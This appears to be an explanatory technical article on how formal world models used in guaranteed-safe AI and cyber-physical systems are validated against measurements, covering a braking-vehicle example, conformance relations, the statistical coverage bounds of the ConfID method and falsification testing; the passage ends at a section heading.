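# Testing Formal World Models Against Observed Reality

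## What a proof about a world model leaves unproved

A formal world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system or a machine affects its surroundings, precise enough for people or computers to prove things about it. Engineers have built such models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and some AI researchers now want to rely on them to keep far more capable AI systems safe. A proof covers every case the model allows, including cases nobody thought to try, but it applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. If the model describes the brakes, the road or the people nearby wrongly, an accident can happen even though the proof is correct. Testing a formal world model means comparing it with measurements of the real thing, to find out how far anyone should trust it and for what use.

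### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of research programmes that share three components. The world model predicts what would happen in the world if the AI system produced a given output. The safety specification defines precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier determines whether the AI system meets the specification, or how likely it is to do so, and produces a certificate that others can check.

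A verifier needs a world model to check outcomes, such as whether a car stops in time. Without one, it can check only inputs and outputs, such as whether a given sensor reading leads to a given brake command. The paper formally defines the verifier's result as an estimate of ψ(π, m), a number between 0 and 1, where π is the policy (the rule by which the AI system picks its actions), m is the world model and ψ is the specification. The number describes how the policy performs in the world of m, but the calculation does not compare m with anything outside it.

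The definition also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overapproximate, meaning that it should allow everything the real system can do and possibly more. No proof inside the model can establish that it meets these requirements, because that is a claim about the world, and someone has to collect evidence for it.

### A vehicle that provably stops

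Take a vehicle moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an obstacle. Its world model makes two assumptions: the brakes come on within 0.5 s of the moment the vehicle detects the obstacle, and from then on the vehicle slows by at least 6 m/s². The specification is that the vehicle never touches the obstacle. For speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the stopping distance in the worst case the model allows is

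vt + v²/2a = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m.

A quicker reaction or harder braking shortens the stopping distance, so 43.3 m is the upper bound in every case. The designer sets the vehicle to react to an obstacle at 45 m, which leaves a margin of 1.7 m and completes the proof.

Then it rains, and the wet road allows only 5 m/s². The vehicle now needs 10 + 40 = 50 m. It hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. A proof checker would pass the proof again the next morning, because the proof contains no error: it established that the vehicle stops *if* it brakes at 6 m/s² or more, and the vehicle didn't. (The real threshold is a little lower. Any road that gives less than about 5.7 m/s² leads to a crash.)

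The numbers are close to ones that regulators use. UNECE, the United Nations commission that issues international vehicle regulations, requires an automated lane-keeping system to avoid a car that cuts in ahead whenever the time to collision exceeds v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v is the closing speed. Multiplying that by v gives the stopping-distance formula above, with a shorter delay. A separate paragraph of the regulation requires the system to adapt its speed to bad weather. Braking at 5 m/s² is a mild assumption for rain. The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, the British guidance for drivers, warns that stopping distances at least double in the wet and can be ten times greater on ice. Doubling would increase this vehicle's stopping distance to about 87 m.

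Something similar has happened to a real car. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer a model racing car along hallways using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. Their world model combined equations for the car's motion with the geometry of the walls, which determines the distance each beam should measure. For seven of the twelve networks that used 21 beams, they proved that the car would never come within 0.3 m of a wall during a seven-second run through a right-angle turn.

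They then drove the car in a real hallway of the same dimensions. The main difference was that some of the real surfaces were reflective, and when a beam reflected off one, the car detected no wall in that direction. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), which uses the same kind of car, describes the effect as gaps that the car perceives in its environment. One of the verified controllers was safe in 9 runs out of 10 with most of the reflective surfaces covered, but in none with them uncovered. A second verified controller fell from 9 safe runs to 2, while one that the verification tool had failed to verify in the time allowed fell only from 10 to 8.

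Even with only ten runs per condition, a fall from nine to zero is hard to attribute to luck, and Ivanov and colleagues got similar crashes in simulation by deleting five beams near the turn. The other five verified controllers, which were trained with a different algorithm, were safe in 9 runs out of 10 even with the surfaces uncovered. The missing variable therefore affected some verified controllers much more than others, although the proofs held equally for all seven. The only hint of this difference during verification was that the tool had to divide the range of starting positions more finely for the two fragile controllers, a sign that small changes in input had large effects.

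### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. In formal methods, verification means proving that a system meets its specification, given the model. In its standard for models and simulations, NASA (2024) uses the word for a related check, whether a model complies with its own requirements and specifications. Neither check requires real-world measurements, but validation does. NASA defines it as determining how accurately a model represents the real world, from the perspective of the model's intended uses.

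The last part of that definition means that a model can be valid only for a particular use. The braking model may be good enough for a dry test track and useless for a wet commute. NASA calls the region of inputs where a model's responses compare well with reference data its domain of validation, and distinguishes this from the model's limits, the wider range over which it produces results. Outside the domain of validation but within its limits, the braking model still returns stopping distances to one decimal place, and they look the same as the validated ones. The standard also requires a written record of every assumption, with the reasons for it and its consequences for the intended use. For the braking vehicle, the record would have two entries, and anyone who read "at least 6 m/s²" could have asked whether that holds in rain.

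Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. People can then test them, which is a fair part of the case for formal world models, even for those who doubt that proofs can ever apply to the physical world.

AI is meanwhile changing how much effort each job takes. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) sets out the current plan of a research programme at ARIA, a British public funding agency. As AI systems search for proofs on a larger scale, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme had already dropped a plan to fund specialised AI for this work, because general-purpose models were improving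 faster than expected. It also extended its tools from the control of physical systems to software and hardware, and a leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Software needs less of a world model than a car does, but it still needs one. For an AI system that translates code, Dalrymple and colleagues list constraints on the program's inputs and an account of what an attacker can and cannot do.

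### Probability and nondeterminism

The braking model allows every deceleration from 6 m/s² upwards and attaches no probabilities to these values. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. A verifier has to check every behaviour the model allows, and the result depends on the worst one.

In a probabilistic model, the vehicle might instead achieve 6 m/s² on all but one stop in 10,000. The verifier can then prove that, in the model, the chance of a crash is at most one in 10,000 per stop. The terminology can mislead, because NASA defines "probabilistic" as pertaining to non-deterministic events, while Dalrymple and colleagues warn readers not to treat "probabilistic" and "non-deterministic" as synonyms.

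The evidence needed to refute a model depends on this distinction. A single stop at 5 m/s², properly measured on a road where the model is supposed to apply, refutes the nondeterministic model. It doesn't refute the probabilistic model, which predicts occasional stops like this. Only a count over many stops can show that they happen more often than the model predicts.

A nondeterministic model requires less knowledge, but it can make safety impossible to prove. If the designer allows for ice, with decelerations down to 0.6 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance grows to 343 m, and a vehicle that reacts at 45 m can no longer be proved safe.

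A model can also combine the two. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. If the set has one member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one. If every distribution in the set puts all its probability on a single outcome, the model is purely nondeterministic. Models between these extremes can include claims such as "the brakes fall short on somewhere between one stop in 10,000 and one in 1,000". The definition therefore covers both Bayesian uncertainty, where somebody can put a probability on the unknown, and Knightian uncertainty (after the economist Frank Knight), where nobody can defensibly do so. For human behaviour, which is hard to model both accurately and legibly, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier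 to check each one. Ammann wants a single framework that can represent both kinds of uncertainty.

The guarantee can also account for doubt about the model. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, given that it has been right so far. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a policy provably safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, that lower bound is about 37%. The value of ε has to come from validation.

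### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank strategies for building world models by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. They describe the evidence for only some of the levels. The last column of the table, including the braking examples, follows from what people must take on trust at each level.

| Level | World model | Example | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
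| 0 | None; the assumptions sit in the training data and the system's design | A network trained to brake directly from camera images | Trials of the whole vehicle in conditions like those of use |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next few seconds of traffic | Comparison of its predictions with recordings kept out of training, especially from unfamiliar conditions |
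| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models | A system that proposes many causal accounts of braking and weighs them | Sufficient weight on models from the scientific literature; accurate forecasts |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, fully audited by human experts | A diagram leading from rain to grip to deceleration, checked by tyre engineers | The audit, experiments on each causal link, and observed frequencies |
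| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | A bound on braking derived from the mechanics of tyre and road | The derivation, measurements of the actual tyres and road, and evidence that the system stays where the laws are accurate |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | A proof that the control program orders full braking whenever its input reads 45 m or less | Evidence that the hardware runs the program as written |

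A "sound abstraction" at Level 4 is a simplified model that covers everything the detailed system can do, but it still depends on measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that also depends on facts about human cells. The state of the vehicle's tyres must likewise be measured. A Level 5 proof avoids this problem by covering all possible worlds, but it guarantees less. It cannot show that the vehicle stops, since the road is icy in some of those worlds.

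The paper predicts that models engineers write by hand will reach Level 4 or 5, and cites the racing car work by Ivanov's group as an example. That seems generous, because Ivanov and colleagues derived nothing from fundamental physics. They fitted the constants in their equations to measurements of the car, assumed that it did not slip sideways, and left out the reflections.

Much current research aims at the middle levels of the table. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn both a predictive model and a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can work on. It cites earlier results in which the abstraction's error can be measured. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, and notes that the more ambitious ones, such as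 sound abstractions of physical laws, remain hard to build. One system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

### How a model can be wrong

A model can fail to match reality in several ways, and different tests look for each.

- **A missing variable.** The braking model has no term for water on the road, and the racing car's had none for reflections. Falsification looks for this: testers deliberately vary conditions that the model ignores and search for an outcome it rules out.
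- **A wrong form.** The formula assumes that braking reaches full strength at once, whereas real brakes take time to build up force. Analysts fit the model's numbers as well as they can and look for a pattern in the error that remains, which is called model discrepancy.
- **A wrong number.** The form is right, but the brakes deliver 5.6 m/s² where the model has 6. Parameter calibration, which adjusts a model's numbers until its outputs match measurements, brings this to light.
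- **A wrong probability.** The model puts weak braking at one stop in 10,000 and it happens once in 500. Probability calibration compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies.
- **Use outside its range.** At 30 m/s the same vehicle needs 90 m. Before deployment, a study of coverage compares the tested conditions with the expected ones; during operation, a runtime monitor checks whether measurements still agree with the model.

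One crash can fit several of these descriptions. The wet-road crash comes from a wrong number if the 6 should have been a 5, from a missing variable if the model should have included water, and from use outside the model's range if the model was only meant for dry roads. Each description leads to a different repair. The designer can lower the number and have the vehicle react at more than 50 m, add a variable for grip to the model and a sensor to measure it, or have the vehicle slow down in rain, as the lane-keeping regulation requires. At 18.8 m/s, the vehicle can stop within 45 m, provided that the road allows it to brake at 5 m/s².

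## When a property proved of a model also holds of the real system

The braking proof failed in the rain because the vehicle did something its model ruled out. If the model had allowed every stop the vehicle could make, the proof would have held on the road too, even if the model had been wrong in other respects. Computer scientists make this idea precise by defining a conformance relation between a model and a system, under which certain properties proved of the model also hold of the system. Rausch and Oehlerking (2018), in *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*, write it as an implication: if the system conforms to the model, and the model satisfies a specification, then the system satisfies the specification. They want the relation to be as permissive as possible, so that many models qualify, while still strong enough to carry over the properties of interest. The choice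 of relation therefore depends on which properties someone wants to prove.

### Three relations, from loose to strict

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) defines three relations. Each compares the system with the model under the same test case, which fixes a starting state and a sequence of planned inputs. Because of disturbances and noise, one test case can produce many traces. The outputs are the quantities people measure, such as the distance a vehicle has travelled. The state is everything that determines the system's future behaviour, and it may include quantities no sensor records, such as brake temperature.

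A model is *reachset-conformant* if, in every test case and at every time step k, its reachable set contains every output the system can produce at that step:

Yₖ(system) ⊆ Yₖ(model).

Under this relation, safety properties, which state that the outputs never enter some unsafe region, carry over from the model to the system. All the system's outputs lie within the model's reachable set, so if that set does not overlap the unsafe region, the system's outputs never enter it. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, first defined the relation formally and proved that it transfers safety properties. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, point out that the relation is also necessary for this transfer. If the system can produce even one output outside the model's set, a safety property that forbids exactly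 that output can be proved of the model but is false of the system.

A model is *trace-conformant* if it can produce every complete sequence of outputs that the system can produce. With T for the set of all such sequences in a test case, the condition is

T(system) ⊆ T(model).

*Simulation conformance* has the same form, but T now contains the sequences of states and outputs together, and a single choice of disturbances in the model has to account for both.

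| Relation | What the model must be able to produce | Properties that carry over | What people must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset | Every output, one time step at a time | Safety: "the vehicle never reaches the obstacle" | Outputs |
| Trace | Every complete sequence of outputs | Also order over time: "once the vehicle has stopped, it stays stopped" | Outputs |
| Simulation | Every complete sequence of states and outputs | Also internal states: "the brakes never overheat" | Outputs and the full state |

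Trace conformance implies reachset conformance, because every output belongs to some trace, and a model that can produce the trace can reach the output. The converse is false, as Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff show with a pendulum. The pendulum hangs at rest until a single disturbance moves it to an angle of either a or −a. It is still there at the next time step because it has not yet picked up speed, so the two measurements are either a, a or −a, −a. The reachable set is {−a, a} at both steps, however, and choosing one value from each set gives four sequences, including a followed by −a, which the pendulum cannot produce. Reachable sets record which values are possible at each step, but not which values can follow one another.

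A safety proof carries over to the real system despite the extra sequences, but a proof of another property may not, even if the model is reachset conformant. In an example from Roehm and colleagues, the real output is a sine wave between −0.5 and 0.5, while the model's output starts anywhere between −1 and 1 and never changes. The model's reachable set is always [−1, 1], which contains every real output, so a proof that the output stays below 1.2 carries over. One can also prove that the model's output is constant, but this is false of the real system.

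The braking vehicle can show the same gap. If it manages only 5 m/s² on a wet road but reacts in 0.15 s, where the model allows up to 0.5 s, it stops after 3 + 40 = 43 m, and at no moment has it travelled farther than the model permits. If distance is the only output, this stop fits the model's reachable sets, and the proven safety guarantee still holds even though the assumption of 6 m/s² is false. The model also implies that the vehicle stands still after 0.5 + 20/6 = 3.8 s, but the real one takes 4.15 s. Standing still means that distance stays the same from one moment to the next, so trace conformance is needed to carry this property over to the real vehicle. The vehicle lacks it, because no trace of the model brakes so gently. Whether a model conforms can also depend on which sensors people fit. Recording speed as a second output would reveal the mismatch even if each moment were checked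 separately, because after 2.25 s the vehicle is going faster than the model allows.

Roehm and colleagues argue for the loosest relation between model and system when safety is the only concern, because a stricter one rules out usable models without any benefit. Testers have to sample the system's random behaviour as well as its inputs.

### Sound models and wide sets

A model that allows more than the system can do is imprecise, but it is still sound for the properties that its conformance relation transfers, meaning that any such property proved of the model also holds of the system. However, some true statements about the system can't be proved from the model. In the sine-wave example, the system's output never exceeds 0.5, but the model's output reaches 1, so nobody can use the model to prove that the system's output stays below 0.8.

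Rausch and Oehlerking observe that a model that permits everything conforms to every system and is useless. They describe the choice of model as an optimisation with two objectives, robust conformance and usefulness, in which the best compromise depends on the intended use and the verification algorithm. The braking model that allowed for ice was robust but of little use for driving. A model that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide, because it may leave out real behaviour that violates the property proved.

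For most models, nobody can compute the exact reachable set, so algorithms return a larger set that encloses it. Lützow and Althoff warn that if engineers check their measurements against one algorithm's loose enclosure and then verify the specification with a tighter algorithm, a real measurement may lie outside the set they verified. The transfer of the property to the real system is valid only if the second algorithm's set encloses everything the first one does.

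Nobody can list everything a physical system is able to do, so no finite number of measurements inside the model's set can prove conformance. A single measurement outside the set refutes it, and testers can search for one. In *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, a paper on a reachability tool, Althoff (2023) claims only that, after a passed check, the verification results transfer to all previous observations of the system. Extending them to the next observation requires a statistical argument, which depends on how engineers chose the width of the sets.

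### Fitting the sets to data

In the simplest case there is only one width to choose. An engineer predicts the vehicle's stopping distance, measures many stops, and reports the prediction as a range, plus or minus α. The smallest α that covers every measured stop is the largest prediction error among those stops.

ConfID, the method of Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, does this for models with many uncertain quantities whose effects build up over time. It starts from a nominal model, the engineers' best guess at the equations, which may come from physics or from ordinary curve fitting. For the pendulum, with time steps of length Δt, it is

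angleₖ₊₁ = angleₖ + Δt · velocityₖ + wₖ

velocityₖ₊₁ = velocityₖ + Δt · (−(g/l) · sin(angleₖ) + τₖ)

measured angleₖ = angleₖ + vₖ

where τ is the motor's torque (suitably scaled), w a disturbance, v the sensor noise, g gravity and l the pendulum's length. ConfID leaves these equations as they are.

Engineers then decide where uncertainty may enter. For the pendulum, it may enter in five places: the starting angle, the starting velocity, τ, w and v. Each gets an interval around its expected value, and ConfID has to find the five half-widths, which are collected in a vector α. In general, the sets are zonotopes, symmetrical shapes formed by adding line segments in several directions. The engineers choose the directions, and ConfID scales the segments.

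Next come the containment constraints. For every measured run there must be deviations β, none larger than the half-widths allow, with which the model reproduces the measurements. To keep this tractable, ConfID replaces the curved equations by a linear approximation around the planned trajectory, so that the condition becomes

|β| ≤ α and Mβ = d,

where d is the difference between measurement and prediction, and the matrix M holds the effect of each deviation on each output. (For reachset conformance, each bound in α recurs once for every step that it covers.) The three relations differ only in how freely β may vary. For reachset conformance, every time step can have its own explanation, even one that contradicts the explanation of the step before. Trace conformance requires a single β for the whole run. Simulation conformance restarts the model from each measured state and requires it to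 reach the next measured state and output together.

Many values of α satisfy the constraints, and very large ones always do if the uncertainties can affect every measured quantity. ConfID picks the values that minimise γα, a weighted sum of the half-widths in which each weight in γ is the amount by which one unit of that half-width enlarges the predicted output sets. The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of variables.

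ConfID bounds the linear approximation's own error and adds this bound, with the sign reversed, to the uncertainty in the original model, so that the original model can reach everything the linear one can. On a simulated drone, this correction enlarged the sets by 7% to 30%. The simulation-conformant model's coverage (the share of unseen runs it could reproduce) was about 96% with the correction, but fell from about 90% to 70% without it as the disturbances grew.

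Sometimes the linear program has no solution. For example, if engineers leave the disturbance w out of the pendulum model, the first equation allows no error, so a single pair of measured states that violates it makes simulation conformance impossible at any width. More often, the program finds a solution and compensates for the model's errors with wider sets. In the experiments, the real pendulum was 5% longer than the modelled one, and ConfID covered the difference with larger half-widths without identifying its cause. The wider sets are enough for a sound proof, but an engineer who wants a more precise model still has to find out that the length is wrong.

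### A pendulum, a drone and an industrial robot

Lützow and colleagues tested ConfID on three systems: the simulated pendulum, a simulated two-rotor drone that was 5% heavier than its model, and recordings of a KUKA KR300, a large six-jointed industrial robot. In each of 50 repetitions, they fitted models to 200 runs and tested them on 100 unseen runs.

ConfID was compared with two alternatives that used the same nominal models. The "residual box" takes the range of the prediction errors on part of the data and uses the rest to rescale it. The other solves ConfID's linear program on part of the data and also uses the rest to rescale the result. In the table, set size is the width per output dimension, relative to ConfID's reachset-conformant model.

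| System and relation | Guaranteed average coverage | ConfID: coverage, set size | Residual box: coverage, set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, trace | 92% | 97%, 1.01 | 91%, 1.30 |
| Drone, simulation | 95% | 98%, 1.67 | 97%, 1.75 |
| Robot, trace | 97% | 98%, 1.00 | 96%, 1.10 |

The averages were close, but ConfID was more consistent. Its reachset-conformant drone model covered at least 90% of the unseen runs in all 50 repetitions. The split version of ConfID fell below 90% in up to 12 repetitions and the residual box in up to 16, because their final scaling used only a small part of the data. The split version's sets were about the same size as ConfID's.

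The results weaken the case for always using reachset conformance, the loosest relation. For the drone, trace-conformant sets were only 1% wider than reachset-conformant ones, and the reachset-conformant models of the pendulum and the drone reproduced none of the unseen traces. Trace conformance was also faster to compute. With 20 time steps, the drone's reachset program took 98 seconds on average and the trace program about 5, because finding one explanation per run requires fewer variables than finding one per step. An engineer who fits a model this way therefore loses little by requiring trace conformance. Simulation conformance, however, requires larger sets, and a set 1.67 times as wide in each of two dimensions has 2.8 times the area.

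The robot is the most realistic of the three cases, but its results need the most qualifications. Each run was a half-second window (five time steps) from one of 34 recorded trajectories, which supplied both the fitting data and the unseen data. The 98% therefore applies to another random half-second of the same movements. It is weak evidence about a new movement or a new payload. The team also smoothed the recordings first, so the guarantees apply to the smoothed signals. For the simulation-conformant robot model, the bound on the linear approximation's error grew without limit over several steps because the friction term changes very steeply near zero velocity, so the team could not report a set size.

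### A promise about the next run

The stopping distances can illustrate the simple idea behind the guaranteed averages in the table. Suppose a team has measured n stops and set α to the largest error so far. How likely is the next stop's error to exceed α?

The argument needs one assumption, that the n stops and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 results is equally likely. The largest of the n + 1 errors is then equally likely to be in any position, so it comes last with probability 1/(n + 1). The next stop can exceed all the earlier ones only if its error is the largest, so

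P(next error > largest error so far) ≤ 1/(n + 1).

Ties only make the probability smaller. After 999 stops, the probability that the next one exceeds the range is at most 1/1,000. The argument doesn't rely on physics or a normal distribution, and it works equally well for a poor nominal model, which has larger errors and a larger α.

ConfID's bound on average coverage extends this to d half-widths:

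expected coverage ≥ 1 − d/(n + 1).

The reasoning is similar. Suppose we solve the linear program for all n + 1 runs. Except in degenerate cases, at most d of the runs determine the solution, and removing any other run leaves it unchanged. If the model fitted to the first n runs fails to cover the last one, the last run must be among those that determine the solution, and by symmetry the probability of that is at most d/(n + 1). With d = 1 this is the bound for stopping distances. The pendulum has d = 5, so 999 runs guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.5%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 4,999 runs. The drone has 16 half-widths and would need 15,999 runs for 0.1%. More flexible uncertainty sets therefore require more test runs, so Lützow and colleagues gave the robot model a restricted set of directions with only 7 half-widths, or 13 for simulation conformance.

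Both formulas describe an average over all the test campaigns the team might have run. A particular campaign can be unlucky and contain only easy stops. The paper's second bound deals with this by giving a confidence that the coverage of the model actually in hand is at least 1 − ε:

confidence ≥ 1 − Σ (n choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

With d = 1 the right-hand side is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same formula that applies to testing without failures. For the pendulum, 500 runs guarantee an average coverage of 99%, but they guarantee only 95% coverage if the chance of falling short must be at most one in a million. Raising that 95% to 98% takes about 1,160 runs. The confidence bound held up well in simulation. Of 2,400 fitted models, 5 had less coverage than the bound guarantees at 99% confidence, while a 1% failure rate would allow up to 24.

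These probabilities apply to single runs. Over 10,000 stops, the expected number that exceed the range is at most 10, and the bound does not limit how far they exceed it. Whether one of them ends in a crash depends on the margin, which is 1.7 m for the vehicle in the example.

The exchangeability assumption is much harder to satisfy than it looks. If all 999 stops took place on dry roads, a stop in the rain is not exchangeable with them, and the 0.1% doesn't apply to it. Including some wet roads may not help much, because the 0.1% is an average over all the stops. Suppose 1% of the test stops were wet and only wet stops exceed the range. An overall rate of 0.1% could then mean that 10% of wet stops exceed it, and if every stop in a rainy week is wet, the overall rate that week is 10%. Wear also breaks the assumption. If the brake pads lose a little grip at every stop, each stop is longer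 than all those before it, and the probability of a new maximum is close to 1.

Engineers often design tests to push a system hard, which is good practice, but Lützow and colleagues note that the bounds then apply to the distribution of the designed tests, not to the distribution in ordinary use. An AI system that uses the model to choose its plans causes a similar problem, because it may favour plans for which the model's errors are unusually large.

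### Assembling a model from tested parts

Large systems are hard to test as a whole. If a product has five parts with four variants each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 versions of the product but only 20 part variants. Testing the variants separately is much less work than testing every version, and it is sufficient if conformant models of the parts combine into a conformant model of the whole.

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the model of each part is reachset conformant, the combined model is too. The result covers parts connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, and any combination of these. Take a brake in which a hydraulic unit turns a commanded pressure into a real one, and friction turns the real pressure into braking torque. If the hydraulic model's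 set of possible pressures contains the real pressure, the friction model receives a set of inputs that includes the true one, so its own set of possible torques contains the real torque. In a feedback loop, the same reasoning proceeds one time step at a time. It works only if the input at each step depends only on outputs from earlier steps, because otherwise there would be no first step to start from.

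The statistical guarantees combine too. The whole can miss only if at least one part misses, so the probability of a miss is at most the sum of the parts' probabilities. If the parts have d₁, d₂, … half-widths and the engineers fitted each part to n runs, the expected coverage of the whole is at least

1 − (d₁ + d₂ + …)/(n + 1),

the same figure as for a single model with all the half-widths. The sets do become wider, because the engineers fit each part without knowing how its errors relate to those of the others.

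The runs used to test a part must be exchangeable with the runs it undergoes once installed in the product. A friction model fitted at low pressures has no guarantee in a car whose hydraulic unit applies high pressures, even if both parts passed their own tests. Teams that work separately can easily violate this requirement, since neither may know how the other's part will behave.

The team demonstrated the method on a real car brake on a test bench. In eight runs, the brake was applied from the equivalent of 100 km/h, at different temperatures and with dry, wet or corroded surfaces. A physics-based model of the whole brake, fitted to six of the runs, also enclosed the measurements from the other two. The team then treated the hydraulic unit as a black box and combined a small neural network for it with simple equations for the friction. The combined model also enclosed the measured torques,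 but its sets were wider than those of the physics-based model.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues say that eight runs are too few for useful guarantees, and their formula confirms this. The model fitted to six runs had six half-widths, which gives an expected coverage of at least 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Even this overstates the guarantee, because the same six runs were also used to fit the nominal model. The combined model has 21 half-widths and eight runs, so the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing 99% expected coverage for the combined model would take 2,099 runs. All eight runs also followed the same sequence of commanded pressures, so they provide no evidence about other ways of braking. The experiment does show that the workflow can be carried out on real hardware, and the theorem about combining parts doesn't depend on the experiment.

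A later test on the same bench showed that changing a single setting can break conformance. The engineers doubled one setting in the pressure controller, a change that a software update could make to a car. Pressure then built up faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 s into the next run the measurements left the old model's sets. The engineers restored conformance by widening the sets to cover the new run, without changing the equations. For changes not yet measured, they recommend adding a margin based on engineering judgement and repeating the safety analysis. The margin makes the model more conservative, but restoring the statistical guarantee requires enough runs of the changed system.

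## Testing a model by trying to refute it

One stop from 20 m/s that takes more than 43.3 m refutes the braking model, but no number of shorter stops proves it. Because of this asymmetry, *On validation and invalidation of biological models* (Anderson and Papachristodoulou, 2009) calls "model validation" a misnomer. Testers learn most by falsification, the search for an observation that the model rules out. If they search hard and find none, they have some reason to trust the model, but how much depends on the tests.

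### Severe tests

A severe test is one that the model would probably fail if it were wrong. The idea goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, and Deborah Mayo later gave it a statistical form. A test that is severe for one error may be useless for another. Suppose the braking model is wrong because wet roads allow a deceleration of only 5 m/s², and suppose the vehicle's reaction delay varies evenly between 0.1 and 0.5 s. With accurate instruments, the chance of exposing the error is as follows.

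| Test | Chance of refuting the model |
|---|---|
| Any number of stops on a dry road | 0% |
| One wet stop from 10 m/s, measuring distance | 42% |
| One wet stop from 20 m/s, measuring distance | 83% |
| One wet stop from either speed, measuring deceleration | 100% |

If testers measure only total stopping distance, they can miss weak brakes because a quick reaction makes up for them. This is less likely at higher speeds, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. One stop on a wet road with an accelerometer on board tests the assumption about braking better than a year of stops on dry roads.

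### The Duhem problem

Suppose a test vehicle stops after 45.3 m. The road may have allowed a deceleration of only 5.67 m/s², in which case the model is wrong. But the vehicle would also have stopped after 45.3 m if it had been travelling at 20.5 m/s when its speedometer read 20, or if the test equipment had registered the obstacle 0.1 s late. In those two cases the model may be correct.

This is the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued early in the twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. The prediction of 43.3 m follows from the model together with a starting speed, a working clock and a correct measurement of distance. A wrong prediction shows that at least one of these is wrong, but not which one.

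Experimenters can narrow down the cause of a failed prediction in several ways. They can measure the same quantity with a second instrument that works on a different principle, such as a radar gun for speed. They can also check an instrument against a known standard, or change one suspected cause and keep everything else the same. Ivanov's group used this last method with their racing car when they covered the reflective surfaces, and most of the crashes stopped.

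Testers can also include the instruments' errors in the prediction. If the speedometer is accurate to 0.5 m/s, the predicted stopping distance at a reading of 20 m/s is at most 45.3 m, and only a longer stop refutes the model. This makes the test less severe, but a stop of 50 m would still refute the model. Testers have to set the allowance before the test, because anyone who enlarges it after each bad result can protect any model indefinitely.

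### Searching for the worst input

Testers can use an optimiser to search for a refutation, as Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) do in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*. They observe that industrial design tools mostly use deterministic models, which predict a single curve for each input. No real system follows that curve exactly, so it is useful to find out how far the system can deviate from it.

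Their measure allows for error in both time and value. Two traces are (τ, ε)-close if, for every sample in either trace, the other trace contains a sample less than τ away in time and less than ε away in value. If testers can observe the system switching between modes, such as gears, both samples must also come after the same number of switches.

The time tolerance τ matters whenever a quantity changes suddenly. If the brake pressure jumps from zero to full at 0.30 s in the model and at 0.32 s in the car, the two differ by the full pressure at 0.31 s, although the curves are almost the same. With τ = 0.03 s, they count as close.

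The search has four steps:

1. Describe the input by a limited set of numbers, such as the throttle position at fixed times.
2. Run the model and the system from the same starting state with this input.
3. Score the pair of traces. A positive score is the distance to the nearest violation of closeness, and a negative score means that the pair violates it.
4. Change the numbers so as to lower the score, and repeat until it turns negative or the budget runs out.

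For the last step, Abbas and colleagues mostly use simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a less promising input. This helps it escape from inputs that are the worst case only among similar inputs.

The main example is a controller that keeps an engine's ratio of air to fuel close to the ideal value. Both versions are computer models. The detailed one, which stands in for the real system, comes from a textbook and contains look-up tables. The simpler one replaces the tables with polynomials so that verification tools can analyse it. The engine runs at constant speed for 85 seconds while the search varies the throttle.

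With τ fixed at 0.01, Abbas and colleagues repeated the search for different values of ε and placed the smallest value that the two versions satisfy between 0.71752 and 0.71832. The search found a throttle input that violates closeness at the lower value, which anyone can check by rerunning that input, but its failure to find one at the upper value doesn't prove that none exists. The comparison is between two computer models, so neither figure is evidence about a real engine.

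For the braking vehicle, the score would be the model's bound minus the measured distance, and the search might vary speed, load and brake temperature. The search would find the combination of heavy load and hot brakes much sooner than random testing would. On a dry track, it would never find failures caused by rain, because it cannot vary how wet the track is.

### Ruling out every parameter value at once

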